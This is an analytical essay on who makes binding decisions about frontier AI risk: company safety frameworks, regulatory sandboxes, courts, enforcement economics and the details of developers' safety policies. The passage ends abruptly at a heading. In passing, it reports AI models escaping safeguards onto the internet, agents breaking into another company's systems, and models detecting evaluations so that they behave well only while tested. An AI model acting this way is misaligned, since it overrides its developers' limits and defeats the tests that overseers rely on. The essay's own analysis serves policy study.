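# Where binding decisions on frontier AI risk are made: voluntary frameworks, regulatory sandboxes and courts compared

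## The three arenas and the question of who decides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some laws define them by the computing power used in training. California's rules apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Much of the argument over the risks of these models is about whether a developer may train or release a model more capable than the last, which has to be decided again with every generation.

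No single institution is responsible for that decision. People who want to influence it turn to different arenas, each with its own procedures and decision-makers. Three of these are the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, the regulatory sandboxes that governments run, and the courts. An arena's decisions may or may not be binding. A decision binds a developer if someone else can enforce it even when the developer disagrees.

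In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether to continue training or release new models. Its post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyberattack ability that the company's own rules label Critical. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and onto the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised. OpenAI resumed training in October without internet access and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*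 (2026). OpenAI made all these decisions itself, including the decision that its new safeguards were good enough to continue.

No US federal agency had a licensing power that it could have used to block a release. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who surveyed the US rules in November 2026, found that the administration had largely favoured voluntary safeguards. Several bipartisan bills would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Congress had passed none of them. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but neither duty requires them to get consent before a release. In the EU, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and can, as a last resort, restrict a model's sale there.

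A judge could also order a developer to halt development, if someone asked. Florida's attorney general requested such an order for ChatGPT in September, as Walker and Lotz reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). His motion was still pending when a group of nonprofits filed their own suit against five developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

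### What frontier risk covers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. The dispute over training and release mostly concerns three dangers from the first two groups, and "frontier risk" means those three from here on.

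One risk is a large-scale cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software faster or more widely than human attackers could. Another is help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The most contested of the three is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay on slowing development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that this danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Most of the governance problem lies in whether developers choose that restraint or are required to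 exercise it.

*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) describes suits by survivors and victims' families who want to hold OpenAI's chatbot liable for a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that the law does not recognise such claims. Whatever the court decides, the harm involved a single user and happened on a known date, and the people who suffered it can go to court. The worst frontier risks, by contrast, have not materialised. If one did, it could harm people who had never used the product, and too many of them for any damages award to compensate.

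Frontier risk can also arise before release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which covers the debate among the two companies' staff over withholding future models, reports that Anthropic has said keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger. A check at release therefore comes too late for some of this risk, and a decision-maker who wants to address all of it needs some say over training and internal use.

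The two kinds of harm get mixed in practice. Eight US states sued OpenAI in autumn 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. In the same suits, the states asked the courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

### Who starts, who decides and what comes out

In the first arena, the developer sets the rules, tests its own models and decides what to do with them. It publishes a safety framework that specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who in the company decides. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (in cyberattack, for example) at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Staff test each model against the thresholds during development, and executives then decide whether to continue training it, use it internally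 or release it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of this activity remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a product, often with relief from some rules or fines. (Programmers also use the word for an isolated test environment.) Firms apply to join. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the regulator picks participants, often in cohorts of four to twenty, and works with them for three months to two years. A sandbox plan sets out what the firm will try and under what conditions. At the end, the regulator writes up what it did and learned in what EU law calls an exit report. Participants' products are typically far from frontier AI. The French data protection authority's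 latest intake, for example, includes a system for sharing home-care data and an acoustic monitor for care homes.

Courts cannot start a case themselves. Someone, such as an injured person, a state attorney general or an advocacy group, has to sue and show that the law gives them a claim. A judge, sometimes with a jury, then decides only the dispute the parties have brought. Along the way, the judge may issue orders, including a preliminary injunction, which requires or forbids some conduct until the case is over. The case may end in a judgment, which determines who was right and what the loser owes. If the parties settle instead, the court may never rule on the law.

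### Kinds of rule, and when they bite

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it applies to everyone it describes. In US usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers granted by a statute. (The EU's AI Act is formally a Regulation, but the EU's legislators passed it, so it is closer to a statute.) A contract is an agreement that the parties can enforce against each other in court; most settlements are contracts. A court order binds the people or companies it names, and a judge can punish them for disobeying it. Developers made a pledge when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. No one can sue them merely for breaking that pledge, though a statute can turn the content of a pledge into a duty.

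The timing of a decision matters as much as its form. A rule set before harm occurs requires the developer to take precautions, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons before releasing it. A developer that skips the test has broken the rule even if nobody is harmed. Liability applies after an injury. If the victim can prove that the defendant is legally responsible for it, the defendant pays.

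The prospect of paying for damage is supposed to make developers careful beforehand, but this incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster from *p* to *q*, and the disaster would do damage *D*. A developer that expects to pay for all of it has a financial reason to install the safeguard whenever *c* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *D*. If *D* exceeds the company's assets *A*, it has that reason only when *c* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *A*. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe would cost OpenAI's owners at most an eighth of the damage, and their expected loss would be lower still if the victims might be unable to prove the cause.

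Rules set in advance avoid that problem, but whoever writes them has to know what to require. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

The two approaches can operate together. Amodei wants an authority that can block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models, and would keep civil liability alongside it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he thinks a company that obeyed every AI rule should still be liable for damage caused by its carelessness. Florida's request does not fit neatly into either category, because it arises from a suit over harm that the state says has already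 occurred but would restrain models that OpenAI has yet to build.

### Postponement or preparation

Critics of the three arenas argue that they postpone or displace decisions that only legislatures can make. Part of their argument is about legitimacy, since neither a chief executive nor a single judge has a mandate to make the public choice of how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The companies concede much of this. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer".

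The other part is about reach. A safety framework covers one company and a court order covers the parties to one case, but the danger may come from whichever developer is least careful. In the same essay, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Its spokesman made a similar point against Florida's motion, asking for rules that apply to the whole industry rather than one company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei also argues self-regulation is not enough, because a single firm that fails to comply could endanger the public. His own company's measures illustrate the weakness of self-regulation. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is trying a 14-day wait before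 it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei presents both steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed outlawing superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). The remark reflects a stronger suspicion that visible activity in other arenas reduces the pressure on lawmakers to act. This causal claim is hard to test because it requires knowing what Congress would have done without that activity.

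The opposing view is that the arenas settle real questions earlier than a legislature could, or prepare the rules that it later passes. The obvious argument for this view is speed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in June that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances extremely fast. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as it disliked the test results. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 statute on reporting cyber incidents, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

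Law has also followed practice in some cases. Utah's sandbox spent its first six months on mental health, which led to a state law on mental-health chatbots. Developers were writing safety frameworks before California required large developers to publish them. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and by November he was proposing that the law require this of all frontier developers. He calls the general mechanism a race to the top, in which one company's responsible practice leads the others to follow. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also induces the others to race to superintelligence, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate" anyway.

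A statute does not guarantee a decision either. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Such a law would bind only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

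Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes legislation itself. Amodei has called since June for binding rules modeled on aviation safety, but he and Casar disagree about what the law should forbid and how much the companies' own measures are worth until it passes. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US federal legislation has largely stalled, and that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 but may find the White House unreceptive.

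## How to tell a binding decision from one that can be reversed or ignored

Until Congress acts, the value of a developer's own measures depends on whether anyone could hold the developer to them. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have released the model a week later without asking anyone. If a court had ordered OpenAI to withhold the model, releasing it would have exposed the company to punishment. Most decisions about frontier AI fall between these two, and six tests help to place them: whether the decision names the party it applies to, sets a specific duty, comes from someone independent of that party, can be enforced, is hard to reverse, and covers frontier risk.

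### Addressee, duty and decider

Scholars of international relations have long had to grade promises between states, which are hard to enforce because there is no world government. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions to describe how closely an international arrangement resembles law. Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds the states. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree, and an arrangement can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were legally binding and highly precise, but no court could rule on an alleged breach.

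These dimensions need only small changes to fit AI developers. An obligation has to fall on somebody, so a decision meets the addressee test if a particular developer can tell that it applies to them. An order forbidding OpenAI to release a named model passes, as does a statute covering every developer above a stated amount of training computation, since each company can calculate how much it has used. A summit declaration that the AI community should proceed with care fails, because every company can read it as meant for the others.

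The specificity test, based on precision, is whether two people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on whether the developer had complied. "Do not release this model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps novices make biological weapons" passes. "Consider a pause where appropriate" fails, because a developer could comply by briefly considering a pause and then carrying on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The study graded only documents, so some of these companies may be stricter in practice.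 Even so, an outsider would struggle to show that any of them had broken a promise worded so vaguely.

Delegation is judged by independence, meaning whether the person who assesses compliance can rule against the developer without suffering for it. A judge whose salary doesn't depend on the parties meets this test. A safety team that reports to the executive who wants to ship the product fails it, however honest its members are. An outside auditor is only partly independent, because the company can replace the auditor next year.

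These tests can conflict, so it would be a mistake to add them up into a score. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. The more exactly a rule settles cases in advance, the less it leaves for a third party to decide. A vague duty to take reasonable care, applied by a strong court, may therefore constrain a developer more than a precise duty that the developer interprets for itself.

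### Enforcement, reversal and reach

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can make a promise believable by arranging to lose something if they break it. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else. The buyer says he will pay only $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now gain him less than $4,000 and cost him $5,000, and the seller can see that he won't do it. An AI developer could do something similar by depositing money that it would lose if it released a model without the tests it had promised.

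Governments have a harder time committing themselves, because a ruler who makes a promise often controls the means of enforcing it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how England handled this problem after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had borrowed money and then delayed repayment or changed the terms, and their lenders could do little about it. The new settlement gave Parliament control over taxation and ended the Crown's power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, but England was also fighting an expensive war with France, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new institutions. North and Weingast's argument still applies readily to AI companies, because people have more reason to trust a powerful actor's promise once that actor has given up the power to rewrite it.

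A decision passes the enforcement test if someone other than the developer can make the developer comply or penalize it for not complying. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) includes two contrasting cases. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall an AI-based medical device or withdraw permission to sell it, so its decisions pass. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release if developers let it, but it cannot compel access, require changes or block a release. If the institute found a model to be dangerous, that finding would fail the test, even if it were independent and very specific.

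George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) helps explain the reversal test. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Policy becomes more stable when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. A US federal statute passes the reversal test because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to repeal it, unless two-thirds of each house override the president. An executive order fails because one person can undo it. Rost records that in January 2025 a new president revoked AI safety requirements that his predecessor had set by executive order. The veto players that protect a statute from repeal also make it hard to pass, which is partly why so much current activity takes place outside Congress.

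Counting veto players isn't enough to tell whether a decision is binding, because one who always wants what another wants adds no stability. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two apparent checks. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. However, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that reading is right, the Trust could not permanently block a weaker safety policy that both groups wanted.

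A decision that passes the test is more binding, but not always better. Mistakes in a rule that is hard to reverse are also hard to correct, and the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe makes early mistakes likely.

The reach test comes from the subject of frontier AI risk rather than from political theory. Suppose a court ordered OpenAI to show a crisis helpline to every user who mentioned suicide. The order would name who must comply, state a clear duty, come from an independent judge, carry penalties and perhaps stay in force for years. But it would not reach large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An order keeping a model off the internet until outside testers confirmed that it stayed within its authorised limits would reach loss of control.

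### Binding, final and effective

People often use "binding" when they mean "final" or "effective". A decision is final when it can no longer be appealed. If Florida won the temporary injunction it has requested, the order would be binding but not final, because OpenAI would normally have to obey it at once, even while appealing. If the highest court that could hear Florida's case threw it out, the ruling would be final but would require nothing of OpenAI.

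A decision is effective if it lowers the risk, which even full compliance does not guarantee. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether each new model tries to evade its controls. If a model detected the test and behaved well only while it lasted, the developer would have complied with a binding rule without making the public any safer. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can detect an evaluation with accuracy of up to 80%.

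A non-binding decision can also be effective. If OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, keeping it from the public lowered the risk about as much as an injunction would have. But OpenAI's choice gives no assurance about what it will do with the next model, when the competitive pressure may be greater or the test results less clear.

Rost's paper is useful for seeing what else the six tests leave out. It judges whole governance arrangements, where the six tests judge single decisions, and it does so on six dimensions drawn from political theory:

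- Legitimacy: those whom a decision binds could reasonably accept the reasons for it.
- Accountability: an independent forum can obtain information, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: outsiders have the authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system.
- Non-domination: the people whom a decision affects can challenge it.
- Subsidiarity: authority is at the lowest level at which it works.
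- Institutional resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one of its parts.

Rost rates each arrangement on six criteria as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments are rated failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and strained on the other two. The EU AI Act is rated strained on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, but failing on none.

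Rost's accountability dimension includes most of what the independence and enforcement tests cover, and corrigibility overlaps with enforcement where the remedy is to stop a system. Rost has no separate dimension for whether a duty is specific or which risks it covers. None of the six tests corresponds to legitimacy or non-domination. An official's secret order, issued without public reasons and with no way for outsiders to contest it, might pass all six. The tests therefore cannot be used to answer the complaint that chief executives and judges lack a public mandate.

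The two approaches also treat self-restraint differently. Rost rates voluntary commitments as strained rather than failing on corrigibility, because companies can modify their own systems and several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests, but concedes that another reviewer could reasonably call this a failure. Under the six tests it is a failure, because no outsider can require the correction. One person made all 36 of Rost's ratings, and the most weakly designed arrangement also governs the most capable models. Rost therefore offers the patterns as hypotheses and does not claim to know whether weak design or growing capability explains them.

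### When a developer keeps a costly rule

The enforcement test has a yes-or-no form, but enforcement comes in very different strengths. One way to measure it is to treat the developer as weighing gains against losses, much as the economist Gary Becker treated offenders in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). On that assumption, a developer keeps a costly rule when

*B* ≤ *p*(*F* + *L*) + *R*

Here *B* is what the developer gains by departing from the rule, and *p* is the chance that someone detects the departure and enforces the rule. *F* is the fine, and *L* is the loss from other orders, such as a suspension of sales. *R* is the loss of reputation, which is outside the brackets because bad publicity doesn't require a conviction. *R* is best read as an expected loss, since a departure that nobody hears about doesn't harm the developer's reputation.

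Two legal caps show how much *F* can matter. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. It priced its initial public offering on 18 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus gives both reported revenue and a run rate, which annualises recent business activity and is not the same as reported annual revenue (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Share Price*, 2026). US rules generally require an independent audit of the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but not of the interim figures, so 2025 revenue is the most reliable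 figure available. It was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

It is also badly out of date because the company has grown so fast. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025. Adding the last quarter of 2025 gives about $35.3 billion for the twelve months to September. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter alone and a run rate of $81 billion a year at the end of October. The table converts California's $1 million cap into minutes of revenue on each basis.

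| Basis | Revenue | Revenue per day | Time to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.6 million | 115 minutes |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | $97 million | 15 minutes |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $184 million | 8 minutes |
| Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | $222 million | 6.5 minutes |

The EU cap is 3% of the preceding year's revenue, or about eleven days' worth, so the faster a company grows, the smaller the cap is relative to its current business. For a fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026, the cap is based on 2025 revenue and comes to about $138 million, which the company took in roughly every 18 hours during the third quarter. For a fine imposed in 2027, revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone puts the cap at about $1 billion.

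Suppose that skipping a required test would let Anthropic release a model two weeks early, and that this would raise its revenue by 5% over those two weeks. (Both numbers are invented.) At the third quarter's revenue rate, *B* is about $129 million, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers. With *L* and *R* set to zero for now, a single California fine could not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. A fine at the EU's 2026 cap would deter it only if Anthropic put the chance of paying the full amount at 94% or more. With a cap of $1 billion, a 13% chance would be enough.

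Other orders affect deterrence much more than California's fine does. Suppose an authority could also suspend the model for two weeks, costing Anthropic a fifth of its revenue in that period, or $516 million. A 25% chance of enforcement would then be enough to deter the company if the fine were $1 million, and a 20% chance would be enough if the fine were the EU's 2026 cap. In this example, the size of the fine makes little difference once a regulator can credibly stop sales.

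### What the calculation leaves out

Companies pay fines out of profit or savings, so measuring a fine in minutes of revenue doesn't show how easily a company could pay it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $1 billion fine would have wiped out the second quarter's profit. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could have paid without much difficulty.

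A regulator may also impose penalties far below the caps. In California the total depends on how a court counts violations, and Stelling and colleagues note that what constitutes a violation is legally unclear. If a court treated a release without the promised safeguards as one violation, the developer would owe at most $1 million. If it counted each day the model stayed on sale as a violation, the developer could owe up to $100 million after a hundred days.

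The gain from breaking a rule, *B*, is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and thezvi quotes a report that the company must pay for some of its largest cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage". A developer in that position keeps paying for chips during a delay, which makes the delay more expensive and raises *B*. The competitive pressure OpenAI complains of also raises *B*, so the same rule is easier to keep when someone enforces it against everyone. Thezvi thinks Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing down in its prospectus, where it commits to bringing in embedded evaluators on its own but holds that the rest has to apply across the industry.

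The developer also partly controls *p*. If a rule concerns tests inside the company, the evidence of a violation may be in files that only its staff can see, and a regulator without inspectors or whistleblowers might never learn of the violation. The condition includes harm to everyone else only if a court or regulator brings it in through *F* or *L*. A developer could satisfy the inequality by breaking no rules and still take a risk that the public would never accept.

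### Reputation, and laws that nobody enforces

If *R* is large enough, a developer will keep a rule even when *p* is zero. The objection that reputation, staff and investors can bind a company without any law rests on this point. Anthropic treats the possible losses as serious. It warns in its prospectus that inadequate safety measures could make regulatory intervention and reputational harm more likely, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company expects it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

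Staff probably have the most leverage. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in trailing annual revenue per employee. That average doesn't mean each departure would cost $6.6 million, but a company with so few people relative to its revenue has good reason to fear a walkout by its best researchers. But when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in 2024 and senior safety researchers left, Rost observes that no accountability mechanism came into play. People who resign deprive the company of their skills, but they also give up whatever influence they had over its next decision.

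Investors are an even weaker check, at least at Anthropic. The founders can outvote ordinary shareholders on most matters, so an unhappy shareholder's main option is to sell. It is also unclear whether investors want more restraint. The shares sold above the planned range of $70 to $78 despite 93 pages of risk factors, which included the possibility that advanced AI poses existential risks, though many buyers may have thought Anthropic would manage those risks well. But a delayed release costs shareholders immediately, so pressure from investors may raise *B* as easily as *R*.

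Developers also partly share a reputation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's models were not responsible. A careless developer's accident would then harm careful developers too, and the careless one would bear only part of the harm. Reputation does influence what developers do, so *R* belongs in the condition. But it doesn't make a decision binding, because nobody can require a company to care more about its reputation than about what it gains by breaking its word.

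A second objection is that a law nobody enforces may bind less than a pledge. This is also correct as arithmetic, because with *p* at zero only *R* is left, and breaking a famous pledge may be more embarrassing than breaking an obscure statute. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires, an example of institutions lagging behind a law's text. (Those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so the delay is more relevant to the rest of the Act.) Nuclear inspection shows that detection isn't enough either. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations.

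Starting with something softer than law may make sense. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists often prefer arrangements with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation because they are easier to agree on and leave more room for uncertainty. Both advantages matter for frontier AI, where nobody yet knows which tests work well.

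However, a new attorney general can start enforcing a dormant law without the developer's consent, whereas the developer can rewrite its own pledge at any time. A developer that plans years ahead therefore has to allow for the law being enforced. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, outside observers said that it had weakened several commitments, and Rost notes that no external body could object or demand a justification. Besides the legal text, the enforcement test therefore has to cover whether the authority has the staff to find violations, whether it has ever used its powers, and how long it took when it did.

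## How a company's safety framework decides, and who can change it

A developer can rewrite its own pledges, but until it does, it has to decide for each model whether it is keeping them, using the procedure in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that have followed.

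### From capability threshold to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What a model at the threshold could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
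| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use them | Keep current protections, such as filters and access controls, or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, at a higher standard |
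| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how staff monitor it | A strong argument that the model won't do this |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log critical development work and get an outside review | A strong argument covering theft by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

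None of these thresholds covers cyberattacks, one of the three frontier risks. Earlier versions of the framework listed cyber operations only as a capability under active assessment, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed that reference in February 2026 without explanation. Anthropic uses other rules, such as its usage policy, for risks that the framework leaves out.

Whether Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research depends heavily on definitions. Suppose developers normally triple their training computation in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computation. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automation was substantially responsible. In July it added that the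 doubling test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It argues that whatever is holding progress back could keep doing so. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the models couldn't replace its researchers outright.

Anthropic's staff decide how to test for all this. Since 2024 the company has avoided fixing the tests in advance because they may miss new dangers, and it says it still can't specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.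 Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. Under the old rule, a crossing would have obliged it to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. According to CBS News, Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

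The results go into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

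One important exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report.

Outsiders are involved late, if at all. Anthropic has to commission an external review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't delay a release. A separate yearly third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic has since brought in embedded evaluators, but thezvi reports that the company gives them less than the employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual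 property.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cyberattack and sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework also go from the advisory group to the leadership, so the people who apply the rules can also change them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite the framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

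Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approved the response to a dangerous capability. The framework named no single responsible official. The company itself revises the framework, and did so again that September.

Both companies' commitments could depend on what their competitors did. OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned that it might not follow its own protocols if others did not adopt similar ones.

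### When Anthropic would have to wait

The two conditions under which Anthropic must delay a model include its allowance for competitors. Both concern models that have crossed, or will soon cross, the automated-research threshold.

Anthropic has a duty to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

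That leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to wait, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. By its own account of the industry, this case is the most likely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay that describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Even when a condition applies, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear enough, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

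### Who can amend the policy

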